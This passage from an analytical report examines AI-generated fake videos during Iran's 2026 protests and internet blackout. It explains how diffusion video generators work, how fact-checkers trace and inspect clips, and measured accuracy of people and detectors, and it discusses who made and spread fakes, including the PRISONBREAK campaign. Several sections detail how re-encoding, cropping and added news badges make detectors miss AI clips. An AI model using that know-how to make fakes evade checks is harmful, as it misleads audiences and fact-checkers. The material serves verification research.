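The usual explanation is that the blackout created an information void, a period when many people look for news of an event but little reliable material is available. NetBlocks said that the vacuum was "resulting in the amplification of pro-regime accounts, AI fakes, and other agendas". Almasi (2026) argues more broadly in *Iran’s internet blackout as media event* that, with people inside Iran cut off, state-aligned commentators and well-funded supporters of Pahlavi dominated the discussion abroad. The essay does not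 measure their audiences, but the basic mechanism is plausible. During a blackout, fakes compete with less real footage, and fewer witnesses can contradict them.

The timing seems to support this, since NewsGuard announced its findings six days into the blackout. But the protests and the killings also peaked on 8 and 9 January. Worldwide interest would have risen that week even with a working internet, and people who make fakes follow public interest, so the dates alone are not enough to separate the effect of the blackout from that of the increased interest.

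Misleading images and videos were also circulating before the blackout. On 3 January, Misbar's *Altered and Misleading Footage Circulating From Iranian Protests* (2026) examined an image that the Israeli Foreign Ministry's Persian-language account had posted of police spraying two protesters with a hose at close range. The image was an altered frame from a real video filmed in Hamadan, in which protesters stand in front of a water cannon. The fact-checkers also found a 2022 video of people destroying surveillance cameras in Sanandaj, and a clip with millions of views that users said showed Pahlavi in Egypt, but which was filmed in Oxford in 2023.

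These examples show that deception about Iran did not depend on the blackout. They explain less about AI-generated video, because two were recycled recordings and the third was an altered photograph. In the Hamadan case, anyone could compare the altered image with the original video, which a BBC Persian journalist had posted on 31 December. Fact-checkers lost this kind of evidence on 8 January.

AI fakes also spread after two events that involved no blackout like Iran's: the capture of Maduro by US forces in early January, and the fatal shooting of Renee Nicole Good by an immigration agent in Minneapolis. Maduro's capture is an imperfect counterexample because real footage was still scarce, as the public could not watch the operation or film him aboard the aircraft. Minneapolis is a stronger one because real videos of the shooting existed, and European broadcasters were able to analyse them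 frame by frame.

Sardarizadeh's experience also complicates the theory. He described the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran as the first major conflict in which his team saw more misinformation made with AI than by traditional means. Iran's January shutdown was longer and more complete than the one during that war, but old footage was the bigger problem in January. If a more severe blackout simply led to a larger share of AI fakes, January should have had the larger share. This comparison relies on one journalist's impression rather than a count.

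The subjects of the videos NewsGuard counted are perhaps the best evidence that scarcity was not the main cause. Before the blackout, the world had already seen real footage of a protester renaming a Tehran street after Trump. Photographs of the government's rallies were also plentiful, yet people made AI versions of both. They apparently wanted a larger crowd or a more striking scene than the cameras had recorded, and more real footage would not have removed that motive.

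The blackout probably did more to help fakes spread than to cause people to make them. Testing this properly would require counts of new AI-generated clips before and after 8 January, and their share of all views of videos about the protests. NewsGuard's total isn't broken down by date. The second shutdown can't settle the question either, because it began on the same day as the war.

The blackout cut off X and TikTok, so most people in Iran could not have seen the seven videos that week. The audience was overwhelmingly abroad, and less likely than people in Iran to notice that a street, a uniform or an accent was wrong.

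## How AI clips are made and how checkers identify them

AFP and The National did not name the software used to make any of the seven clips. The National cited OpenAI's Sora 2 only as an example of an available tool, and the NewsGuard analyst in Chopra's report spoke of "AI video generators" in general. The clips may well have come from several programs, but most video generators now work in much the same way, which helps explain the errors that checkers look for.

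### From a prompt to a clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models, neural networks that learn to remove noise. To train one, developers take a huge collection of videos with descriptions and add random noise to each, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that no picture remains:

noisy clip = a × original clip + b × noise

As b rises and a falls, less of the original clip is left. The network estimates the noise from the noisy clip and the description. Developers adjust the network until its estimates are good. Subtracting the estimated noise gives an estimate of the original clip.

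To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise, so there is no original to recover. The network estimates the noise anyway, the program removes part of it, and the two steps repeat, often dozens of times. The first rounds set the rough layout, such as where the street, the van and the crowd go, and later rounds fill in faces and textures.

The prompt guides every round. In a common method, the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

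estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

If w is 1, this is simply the estimate with the prompt. Higher values push the clip closer to the words.

The frames also have to match, or a protester's coat might change colour from one frame to the next. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, describe how early systems made a few key frames and then filled the gaps between them. Newer systems refine all the frames of a clip together. One of them, LTX-Video from the company Lightricks, first compresses video by a factor of 192. This reduces five seconds of video at 768 by 512 pixels and 24 frames a second from about 142 million colour values to about 740,000 compressed values. In each round, the network compares every part of the compressed clip with every other part, both within and across frames. A decoder then turns the result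 into pictures. On a high-end chip, LTX-Video can make five seconds of video in two seconds.

Many generators also accept a still image, which becomes the first frame. This makes news easier to fake, because a real photograph supplies the right buildings and uniforms. In June 2025 Israel's foreign minister posted a clip that appeared to show an explosion blowing open the gates of Evin prison in Tehran. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reports that the clip was probably made with AI. One sign was that it contained still images of the gates from an article published in 2021.

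This process doesn't require the generator to keep track of objects the way a physics simulation does. In training videos, broken glass tends to appear when someone hits a car window, so a generator can add shards near the blow without removing any glass from the window. This is a plausible explanation for the shards in the Basij clip, though nobody can determine the cause of a particular error just by watching the video.

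Bodies probably merge for a similar reason. Each person in a dense crowd takes up few pixels, and compression leaves even less detail to separate one sleeve from the next, or a person from a banner. The network learns what writing looks like from pictures of it, so on a small shop sign, a shape halfway between two letters may fit the scene well enough to remain after every round of refinement. A short sign spelled out in the prompt, such as "Trump St", is easier to get right than a whole street of Persian shopfronts.

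### Finding the source

The surest way to identify an AI-generated clip is often to find the person who made it. Fact Crescendo's *The Viral “All Eyes On Iran” Video Is AI-Generated* (2026) describes how fact-checkers did this for a video of a night march lit by phones. They ran a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online, on screenshots from the video. One match was an Instagram repost with a statement from the artist about her use of AI. The repost led them to her account, where she had posted the video on 11 January. AI detectors also suggested that the video was generated.

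An admission by the person who posted the earliest known copy of a clip is among the strongest evidence of how it was made. The woman who posted this one said she was recreating a real video of people in Tehran turning on their phone lights after the government had shut off the street lighting. Her admission establishes how she made the clip, but not whether those events happened.

Checkers often can't trace a clip to its origin, because the maker has deleted the post or first shared the clip in a private chat. Genuine footage from Iran was also hard to trace. The Kahrizak mortuary videos reached the public through intermediaries, so a checker who treated an unknown origin as a sign of fakery would have rejected some of the most important evidence of the killings.

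Searching for earlier copies is most useful against recycled footage. On 30 September 2026 an X user posted a video as breaking news of thousands of Iranians in the streets. Malashenko (2026) of the fact-checking site Lead Stories found the same footage in posts from 31 December 2025. An earlier copy disproves a claim that footage is new, but finding none proves little, because newly generated clips and newly uploaded genuine ones both lack earlier copies.

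Checkers can also compare a clip with maps and photographs of what it supposedly shows. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), a guide from the US fact-checkers PolitiFact, recommends looking up any visible street or shop signs on Google Maps. PolitiFact also checked a video from March that supposedly showed the US aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln sunk by Iran, and found that the lines on the ship did not match those in photographs of the real carrier.

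Checking whether a scene matches the season is a cruder method. Iran International reported that viewers doubted one video of a pro-government rally because the trees looked too vivid for midwinter in Tehran. The viewers may have been right, but some trees are evergreen, and phones and editing programs often strengthen colours. A winter photograph of the same street would be much better evidence.

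These comparisons can disprove a clip's claimed place or date, but a match doesn't rule out AI, because an image-to-video program can generate fake footage starting from a real photograph of the right street.

### Visible and audible errors

Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* is an example of inspecting a still image for artefacts. The shop signs made no sense in Persian. Siwei Lyu, a media forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, noticed that a broom blended into a hose and that two figures had distorted bodies. He also found that the lines in the image did not converge on the same point, as the edges of a straight street should in a photograph. Even so, Lyu only called it "likely AI-generated". Full Fact also took into account that no credible outlet had published the image.

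DW listed several signs that the phone-light video was AI-generated: the bird's-eye view, the lack of visible faces, the regular pattern of the lights, and unnaturally distorted hands and phones. The distorted hands are much stronger evidence than the first two signs, which real drone footage of a crowd at night would also show.

Even a clear artefact may not show that the whole scene is fake. DW examined an agency photograph captioned as showing armed security forces in Tehran on 8 January. The man pictured had shoes that did not match, part of his right hand seemed to be missing, and his shadow did not fit his body. Such errors suggest the use of AI software, but they can also appear when AI enhances an image of a real scene. To tell an enhanced image from a generated one, a checker needs the original file or another picture of the same moment.

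Cameras can also produce flaws that resemble AI artefacts. Many phones record an image line by line, so fast-moving objects can look slanted. In poor light the picture becomes grainy, and the focus may drift in and out. Because of this resemblance, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, included real videos with such flaws in a test of AI detectors. Someone filming a protest at night while running would produce several of these flaws at once.

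Clip length is a weaker clue. Tuquero notes that some generators, including Google's Veo, could not make clips longer than eight seconds, so a video made up of pieces of that length is suspicious. But many real clips are this short, and a user can join generated clips or extend them with other software.

Checkers need to examine the sound separately from the picture. In AI clips, background noise may be too quiet for the place, or voices may be audible but unintelligible, Tuquero writes. During the war in March 2026, the Israeli prime minister's account posted a 72-second video in which he seemed to speak Persian. The picture was real but the voice was AI-generated, according to *AI on the frontlines*, the European Broadcasting Union's survey of its members' fact-checks.

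### Watermarks and AI detectors

Some generators add a watermark, either a visible logo or a hidden pattern that only special software can read. Users shared pictures of US soldiers supposedly captured by Iran that still had the Google Gemini logo in the corner. Google's hidden watermark, SynthID, helped the Spanish fact-checkers VerificaRTVE check a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that Iran's embassy in Austria had published. The EBU reports that Google's tool identified the picture as made with Google AI.

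Finding a hidden watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's software produced or edited the file. Finding none is much weaker evidence that AI was not used, because the clip may come from another company's generator or the mark may not have survived copying and editing.

AI detectors can be used on unmarked clips because they look for statistical traces that generators leave in pixels or motion, or for mismatches between sound and picture. Fact-checkers often quote detectors' scores. In June 2026 a video that supposedly showed Iranian soldiers firing a rocket at a US helicopter reached 4.9 million views, and the detector Hive Moderation rated it 99.4% AI-generated, according to The Express Tribune's *Viral video of Iranian soldiers launching rocket at US military helicopter* (2026). That score would mean a 99.4% chance that the video was AI-generated only if 99.4% of similar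 clips with the same score were AI-generated. Alimardani and Gregory add that users often can't tell whether a detector suits the kind of manipulation in a given clip, and that most detectors work poorly on low-quality social media video.

Experts can also disagree after a thorough examination. On 15 June 2025, during the earlier war with Israel, Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. The strike and its victims were real. But detectors used by the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, run by Alimardani's organisation, WITNESS, found evidence of generative AI, and the group's experts saw physical inconsistencies. BBC Verify and the forensics researcher Hany Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. The clip was a recording of a security-camera screen and had no metadata, the data in a file that can show when and how it was made. Filming a screen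 adds distortions, which may have contributed to the disagreement. Alimardani and Gregory treat the case as unresolved.

### The crowd with the flag

DW's fact-checkers judged the pro-government flag video by what they could see in it, and published no detector score, watermark or original post. Two of their clues, the indistinct faces and the wide-angle views, are common in real footage of large crowds. The person who seems to emerge from the flag is much better evidence, because bodies and cloth don't merge in real life. The video was probably AI-generated, as DW concluded, but there is less evidence for this than for the phone-light video, whose maker explained what she had done.

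Iran International described a similar case the day before. A widely shared photograph from the rally of 12 January showed people carrying a large flag, with one person apparently inside the cloth. Users also noticed irregularities in the lettering. Iran's flag repeats the phrase "God is great" 22 times in stylised script along the edges of its green and red bands, so a checker can compare the writing with the official design.

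Nobody has established a link between the photograph and the video. DW does not mention the photograph, and Iran International does not mention the video. The photograph could be a frame from the video, or someone could have made the video from the photograph with an image-to-video program. They could also be unrelated, since huge flags are standard at these rallies.

The difference matters because DW's verdict applies only to the video. If the photograph came first and was genuine, the person in the cloth might have an ordinary explanation, such as a gap between two panels that a generator then turned into something impossible. A manufacturer could also have printed the script badly. Iran International reported what users had noticed, without a forensic examination. Comparing the people around the flag in both pictures, and finding the earliest copy of each, would probably show whether they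 are related.

### The helicopter report

The dispute over state television's helicopter clip was about whether it used a green screen, a technique that film and television studios used long before generative AI. On 12 January the state broadcaster's news service, IRIB News, posted what it called the first aerial video of Tehran residents marching in support of the Islamic Republic. A reporter appeared in front of the view, and X users attached a note accusing the broadcaster of using a green screen. With this technique, also known as chroma key, a crew films a person in front of a plain green background, and software replaces the green with other footage.

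According to Iran International, the users' note listed unnatural edges around the reporter, mismatched lighting and shadows, and a lack of realistic depth of field (the blurring of things nearer or farther than the lens's focus). It also listed wind that moved his hair but not his clothes, and the lack of a seatbelt or headset.

The argument from the edges and shadows is the strongest of these arguments, because combining two recordings often leaves such mismatches, though compression can also damage edges. The argument from the wind is weaker, since hair moves more easily than a heavy jacket. The missing seatbelt may only mean that the crew was careless.

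The reporter defended the footage as authentic in a second video, but some users thought that one had inconsistencies too. X's chatbot, Grok, also labelled the clip "manipulated with chroma key", according to The New Region's *IRGC-affiliated media denies alleged doctoring of pro-Iranian gov’t protest video* (2026). This adds little evidence, because a chatbot's answer is not a forensic examination and Grok may have drawn on the same posts that made the accusation. In March, it kept wrongly labelling a genuine picture of a bombed Iranian school as old for hours, the EBU reports.

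No one has published a forensic verdict on the helicopter clip. An investigator with the original file could check whether the reporter and the city shake together as the helicopter moves, and whether sunlight falls on both from the same direction. If users are right that the reporter was filmed in front of a green screen, he was not above the march when he spoke. That alone would not make the clip AI-generated, and the crowd could still be real. It also would not establish whether the footage of the march was recent. Users suspected that another post showing large crowds reused older material.

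A month later, another rally video led to a similar argument. Users said that someone had enlarged the crowd in Ilam, in western Iran, by mirroring part of the picture. According to Grok's response, the footage did show signs of editing but was not entirely AI-generated. Fars, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, complained that "hostile movements" had called the pictures a product of artificial intelligence. This complaint addressed only the accusation of AI generation, which was weaker than the accusation of mirroring. Mirroring doesn't require AI, and anyone with the video can test for it by flipping one half of a frame and laying it over the other.

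### How well people recognise AI video

People do better than chance in most recent experiments, but not by much. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 adults without professional experience in AI or video production. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 US adults in November 2025, two months before NewsGuard's announcement, using everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the footage most similar to protest videos. Nine generators made its AI clips by continuing the first frames of real videos of wars, disasters and other crises. Liu and colleagues tested 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists on clips that had been compressed and sometimes cropped, as happens when people repost videos.

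| Study | Viewers | Clips | AI clips recognised | Real clips mistaken for AI | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 36 | About 57% | 36% | 60% |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 18 each, from a pool of 42 | Not separated | Not separated | 62.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | About 17,900, with three judgements each | 60.3% | 22.8% | Not given |
| Liu and colleagues | 225 | 22 | 44.5% | 33.1% | 54.7% |

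The last result is no better than someone would get by calling every clip fake, because 12 of the 22 clips were AI-generated. The specialists did no better than the students, but 13 people are too few to say much about specialists in general.

In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers called about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones AI-generated. That is less than half of all their answers, so the figures don't support the study's conclusion that participants leaned towards assuming clips were synthetic, though they recognised only about 48% of real nature scenes as real.

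Recognition rates also vary widely between generators. Viewers in that experiment recognised 79% of the image-to-video clips, which are made from photographs, but only 43% of the text-to-video ones. The researchers used Veo 3 for the text-to-video clips and the LTX model for the others, so the gap may reflect the quality of the two programs. In *DF26* (2026), a test with newer generators, image-to-video clips were harder than text-to-video clips for both people and detectors to identify. In the crisis experiment, reviewers recognised 75.8% of the clips from one open-source generator, OmniWeaving, but only 45.1% from Kling and 40.7% from Seedance 2.0, both commercial Chinese models. All five reviewers took 633 of the generated clips for real.

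Most of these viewers had only the picture and couldn't look for the original post or read the replies, so the results measure how well people judge by eye. On average, participants in Xue and colleagues' experiment predicted their own scores almost exactly but ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high compared with other people. Those who were too certain of their individual answers were also more willing to share the videos, though the experiment doesn't show that the certainty caused this.

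### What visual clues are still worth

By late 2026, a clear visual error was still evidence that a clip was AI-generated, but a lack of errors was very weak evidence that it was real. Extra fingers, once the best-known sign of an AI image, had become an unreliable test by March, according to Tuquero. Tal Hagin, an analyst in Israel who collects examples of misinformation, told her that even experts were finding fakes harder to identify.

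Many people still use older or cheaper software, so simple errors still appear. In March the Belgian broadcaster VRT examined a video of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa tower in Dubai. Its fact-checker thought the smoke and debris looked like a cartoon and attributed the clip to a slightly older model. For better fakes, comparing the video with the real world stays useful longer than looking for glitches, because a generator can draw an aircraft carrier without visible glitches and still put the wrong lines on its deck.

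In other cases, visual clues only raise suspicion. In April, researchers and social media users pointed to inconsistencies in videos of armed women who supported the Iranian government. Euronews could not verify the videos, and the authorities had not acknowledged that any were fabricated.

Fact-checkers are more likely to catch clips with visible errors, like the flying glass in the Basij video. If some of January's AI-generated protest videos had no such errors, they are the most likely to be missing from NewsGuard's list of seven.

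### How well AI detectors do

Researchers often compare detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI clip a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%. Seven detectors that had reached between 67.6% and 98.6% in earlier tests were close to guessing on Liang and colleagues' crisis clips, averaging between 43.9% and 57.3% depending on the generator. *DF26* similarly reports that two detectors that analyse motion scored 94.3% and 92.3% on an older test but lower on the newer one.

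Liu and colleagues set a stricter condition, allowing each detector to flag only 1% of real videos by mistake. The best of their 18 detectors, WaveRep, then caught only 14.1% of the fakes. WaveRep looks for fine traces in the pixels, which compression removes. In a separate test, its AUC fell from 93% to about 50% within five rounds of the kind of re-encoding that happens when people repost a video.

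Reposting can make AI clips harder to detect, both by degrading the picture and by adding graphics such as news badges. Liang and colleagues re-encoded their clips, shrank them, reduced them to eight frames a second and added a fake news badge. Detectors built on multimodal language models, which can analyse both text and pictures, caught an average of 46% of the original AI clips but 1.4% of the altered ones. Adding the badge alone to re-encoded clips reduced the share caught from 29.9% to 14%, even though the scene was the same.

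False alarm rates are just as unpredictable. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) reports tests of detectors that were set to wrongly flag 5% of the real videos in their own benchmarks. Each detector flagged 15% or more of the clips in at least one other collection of real videos, and one flagged between 26% and 31% in every other collection. Low frame rates and low resolution were among the causes. Phone footage shared through Telegram and X often has both, so detectors could wrongly flag real videos from Iran much more often than their developers advertise.

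These researchers mostly tested detectors whose code is public. Their results don't show how accurate Hive or other commercial services are, though those services must handle the same compression and new generators.

### Why half of a good detector's alarms can be false

Even a detector far better than these would mislead people who ignored how rare fakes are among the videos it checks. Suppose a hypothetical collection of 1,000 protest clips included 100 made with AI, and a detector caught 90% of the AI clips and wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. It would flag 90 AI clips and 90 of the 900 real ones, so half of the clips it flagged would be real.

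The same hypothetical collection illustrates some of the measured error rates. The detector D3 performed best overall in Liu and colleagues' test.

| Who or what checks the 1,000 clips | AI clips flagged | Real clips flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical detector | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| WaveRep, at the strict setting | 14 | 9 | 61% |
| D3, at its normal setting | 74 | 395 | 16% |
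| Liang and colleagues' human reviewers | 60 | 205 | 23% |

If half of the 1,000 clips were AI-generated, the hypothetical detector would flag 450 clips correctly and 50 wrongly, so 90% of its flags would be right. Fact-checkers are closer to this situation than platforms, because they usually examine clips that already look suspicious. A platform that scanned every upload from a protest would mostly flag clips wrongly, and many of those clips would be genuine footage of the protest.

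A detector can also mislead when it doesn't flag a clip. WaveRep would leave 977 of the original 1,000 clips unflagged, and 86 of those would be AI-generated. That is nearly 9%, compared with 10% of all 1,000 clips.

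## Who made and shared the fakes, and why

Proving that a clip is AI-generated doesn't show who made it. The person who made it may have no connection to the account that made it popular, and neither necessarily supports the side that benefits. News reports often conflate these roles. Chopra writes that "both pro- and anti-government actors" created NewsGuard's seven videos, but the specific examples in the report all describe users sharing or posting them.

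NewsGuard apparently sorted those users by which side their posts supported. Neither AFP nor The National reports that the company traced any clips to an organisation or a state, and neither names anyone who made one. Chomnalez said that foreign users were "turning to AI video generators", which suggests that some of them made their own clips, but doesn't show which users did.

The person who posts a fake may not have made it, as with a clip from the June 2025 war that appeared to show Iranians marching and chanting "we love Israel". A Facebook user presented it as a sign that Israel was giving them hope. According to AAP FactCheck's *Iranian pro-Israel chant video is AI-generated*, a reverse image search led to a TikTok account that was apparently the source. The Facebook caption is good evidence of what that user wanted people to believe, but not of what the TikTok user wanted.

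### Sympathisers

The simplest explanation for many of the January clips is that people with strong feelings about Iran made or shared them. The woman who made the phone-light video said the protests had inspired her, and DW reports no link between her and any campaign.

Some sympathisers don't mind that a picture is fake. Tress reports in *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* that Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur for the Palestinians, shared an AI-generated picture of dead Iranian girls in the first days of the 2026 war. She defended the post by saying, "The picture is not the issue: the facts are." Someone who knew that a Tehran protester really had put Trump's name on a street sign could defend the AI-generated version in the same way. They may sincerely believe the message and not care whether viewers mistake the pictures for real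 footage.

It is hard to know how many fakes come from individuals and how many from organised campaigns. Researchers find campaigns by looking for repetition, such as identical posts or accounts that always promote each other. A person who makes one clip and posts it once leaves no such pattern, so published research will tend to overstate the share of fakes that come from campaigns.

Accounts that post the same text may belong to real people. For Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate*, European public broadcasters examined at least 17.5 million comments on their Instagram and Facebook pages from April 2025 to March 2026. The largest coordinated group supported Reza Pahlavi and posted tens of thousands of comments, often in nearly the same words. The same misspelt hashtag appeared under several broadcasters' posts. Most of the broadcasters judged that the majority of these accounts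 belonged to real members of the Iranian diaspora, who had probably copied the text from messaging apps, though the German news programme Tagesschau also found some accounts that looked automated. These were written comments, but people could share a video in the same way, and a fact-checker who saw it on fifty accounts at once might wrongly suspect a bot network.

### Accounts paid for views

Other account holders may care little about Iran and post for money. X shares revenue with some users whose posts attract a lot of attention, and Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* describes this as a direct financial incentive to produce sensational content. The most detailed evidence comes from a BBC Verify report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline, but it covers the war that began on 28 February, after the protests, and possibly different people.

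BBC Verify found AI-generated videos and fabricated satellite images of the war with hundreds of millions of views in total. One video, of missiles striking Tel Aviv, appeared in more than 300 posts. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that "99%" of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to "game monetization" (attract views for payment). His view carries some weight because X can see which accounts it pays and outsiders can't. But the BBC's report includes no data to support the figure, and X did not answer the BBC's questions about the payment programme. Bier also had a reason to prefer a financial explanation, since he was announcing a change to the payment rules as the remedy.

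Timothy Graham, a digital media expert at the Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that X might pay about $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. He said an account needs a paid subscription and five million views in three months to qualify.

At those rates, the January clips would have earned almost nothing by themselves. Even if all 3.5 million views had come from verified users on X, the seven videos would have earned $28 to $42 in total. The most-viewed known post of the Basij clip would have earned $6 to $9. A new account with all 3.5 million views would still have fallen short of the payment threshold.

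Money could still have been a motive, because X pays for an account's whole output and a popular clip attracts followers for the next one. Bier said that X had found one man in Pakistan managing 31 accounts that posted AI-generated war videos. All 31 had been hacked, and on 27 February, the day before the war began, someone renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar. An account's age and earlier posts are therefore poor evidence of who runs it now.

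Bier also said that people in Pakistan were running "IDF Girl" accounts, named after the Israel Defense Forces. If he was right that nearly all these users wanted money, the side an account appeared to support was very weak evidence of its owner's politics.

*How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes the largest known example: two networks, with 41 X accounts between them, that promoted Iran's side in the war, partly with AI-generated videos. During the first month, one network drew more than 772 million views and the other more than 370 million. In each, at least 80% of reposts were of other accounts in the same network. Several Iranian embassies shared posts from the larger network, but ISD found no other sign of state backing and could not tell whether the operators wanted money or had political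 aims.

By a rough estimate based on Graham's rates, the larger network could have earned at most $6,200 to $9,300 in a month and the smaller one at most $3,000 to $4,400. The true amounts were surely lower, because many viewers were not verified users. Either sum would be poor pay if split among dozens of people, but it might be well worth the effort for one person running twenty accounts in a low-wage country. A financial motive is therefore possible, but these sums do not show that there was one.

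X's new rule might have provided a better test of whether users posted fakes for money. The company said that from 3 March, users who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it would temporarily lose their share of revenue, and would lose it permanently after a second offence. If almost everyone was posting for money and X enforced the rule, the number of fakes should have dropped sharply. But Joe Bodnar of ISD told AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded". Either X rarely enforced the rule or many users had other motives. X did not tell AFP how many accounts had lost payments.

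The rule came seven weeks after NewsGuard's announcement, and a clip of a street protest might not count as armed conflict under it. The European Digital Media Observatory had concluded that some people made false footage of the January protests to earn money, but no one has published payment records for any of the seven videos.

### PRISONBREAK and other campaigns against the government

Organised opponents of the Iranian government were using AI-generated video well before the protests. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025) investigated one such campaign for the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The campaign, which they named PRISONBREAK, consisted of more than 50 X accounts that posed as ordinary Iranians and urged others to revolt.

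Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the researchers, first noticed 37 accounts that posted the same content and hashtags at the same hours. The team then compared account details, posting times and connections between accounts, and expanded the list to 53. About half had registered with the same unusual email domain. The researchers say all the accounts were created in 2023, although their published list gives February 2025 for one. About 99.5% of the posts came after the network became active in January 2025. At least three-quarters were made through X's website rather than its phone app, and activity rose and fell with the working day in the Middle East.

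Real activists may share hashtags and whole paragraphs, as Pahlavi's supporters did, but they are much less likely to use the same obscure email domain, stay silent for over a year and then all post during office hours. This combination of evidence justifies Fittarelli and colleagues' high confidence that the network was coordinated and inauthentic.

The network's best-known fake was the clip of Evin prison's gates exploding that Israel's foreign minister shared. Israel bombed the prison on 23 June 2025, between 11:17 and 12:18 local time, according to Human Rights Watch. A PRISONBREAK account posted the video at 12:05, a minute before the earliest real video of the aftermath that the researchers found on X. The minister reposted it about an hour later. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD also used it and later removed it, according to DW. From 12:36, PRISONBREAK accounts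 told people in Tehran that the area was safe and that they should go and free the prisoners.

The campaign did not depend on AI. Its accounts also fabricated BBC Persian reports, and in three cases they presented recordings of people chanting against Khamenei as scenes from their own neighbourhoods. Other users had posted the same recordings five or six days earlier.

The researchers are much less certain about who ran the network. They consider an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, the most likely operator. They rate the likelihood of US government involvement as medium-high and that of another government as low, and they stress that they cannot attribute the network conclusively. X has account data that might settle the question, but outside researchers can't see it. The team sent X its list of accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when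 it published two days later.

Their case that Israel was behind the video relies heavily on timing. They argue that the operators probably knew about the attack in advance, because they had a video ready while bombs were still falling. But the video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and image-to-video software can turn an old photograph of a gate into a six-second clip much faster than that. The researchers accept that a professional team could conceivably have made it without advance notice. The foreign minister's repost is also weak evidence, since experienced newsrooms had taken the clip for real too.

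Other evidence is harder to dismiss. Within an hour of the last strike, the network posted a second, professionally edited video about the prison. Another account, TelAviv_Tehran, which openly promoted friendship between Israelis and Iranians, had posted its own AI-generated video of the prison on fire four minutes after the fake explosion. The researchers also checked 83 accounts that had reposted one of TelAviv_Tehran's posts. Seventy appeared to sell engagement, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. Two unrelated customers could have hired the same seller, so this overlap doesn't prove that the operations had a common owner. The researchers have only medium confidence that the two coordinated.

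Their formal comparison of suspects includes only governments, not a private opposition group acting on its own, although such a group would have been less likely to know Israel's targets beforehand. The published evidence makes Israel the most likely suspect but does not prove its involvement.

PRISONBREAK was still active when the study came out, three months before the protests. Nobody has published evidence connecting it to NewsGuard's seven videos. But PRISONBREAK does show that an anti-government clip on X can come from a professional team posing as Iranians. NewsGuard's label "anti-regime users" would not reveal that.

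Other campaigns supported the same side. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn describes findings by the Israeli press and Citizen Lab about operations that promoted Pahlavi, partly with an AI-generated video of him walking through a "Free Tehran" with the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Few viewers would have mistaken that video for news footage. On 15 January 2026, Al Jazeera reported that a network allegedly linked to Israeli interests was amplifying slogans about the protests. A brief summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) mentions bots and influencers, but no AI-generated video.

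### The water cannon picture

On 1 January, Al Bawaba's *Israel uses AI propaganda to fuel protests in Iran* (2026) reported that critics were accusing the Israeli government's official Persian-language account of posting a manipulated or AI-generated protest image. The image was apparently the altered Hamadan picture that Misbar examined two days later.

Misbar did not confirm the claim that the account posted an AI-generated video of a water cannon. The post contained a still image, and Misbar concluded only that it was "digitally altered", without identifying the software. The protesters' hands merged with their bodies, one foot was missing, and the writing on the officers' vests was gibberish that differed from vest to vest. AI software often makes such errors, so the image was probably AI-enhanced.

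Misbar attributes the manipulation to the Foreign Ministry's account in its heading, but its evidence shows only that the account posted the picture. Ministry staff may have altered it themselves or found it already altered on social media. Either way, they were responsible for publishing it, and the caption made their purpose plain by describing the Iranian people as unafraid and their government as trembling.

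### The Iranian government's side

Research on the Iranian government's online activity in January found mostly text, although the government had an obvious interest in pictures of large, loyal crowds. For *Axis of amplification* (2026), ISD collected nearly 800 English-language posts published on X, Facebook and Instagram between 28 December and 17 January by accounts that researchers had already attributed to Iranian state media and diplomats. The posts used the term "riots" about six times as often as "protests", and many blamed the United States and Israel for the unrest.

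This is framing, or choosing words that give real events a particular meaning, and it requires no fabricated footage. The only AI-generated material ISD mentions is a set of images on pro-Hezbollah channels that threatened US military bases. The study is therefore good evidence of what the government wanted foreigners to believe, but no evidence that the government made the AI-generated rally videos.

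The state-linked accounts were nearly silent about the protests in English until 8 January. ISD interprets this as an attempt to keep foreign attention off the protests. Souzanchi of Factnameh gave DW another possible explanation, that the authorities seemed confused at first and had no strategy. The accounts became much more active on the day ordinary Iranians lost the internet, when few witnesses could answer them.

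*Iranian Influence Operation Floods X With Anti-Protest Messaging* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), identified at least 289 covert X accounts that posted identical Persian text within a minute of each other, mostly in replies. Their 30,000 or so posts averaged about 600 views each. Most of the accounts shared graphics with logos of the Basij or its online units. Any supporter could copy a logo, but the accounts' activity also fell sharply after the blackout began, which would be expected if the operators were in Iran and used ordinary connections. FDD is a Washington policy institute that uses the findings to call for more sanctions. It does not report any AI-generated video from these accounts.

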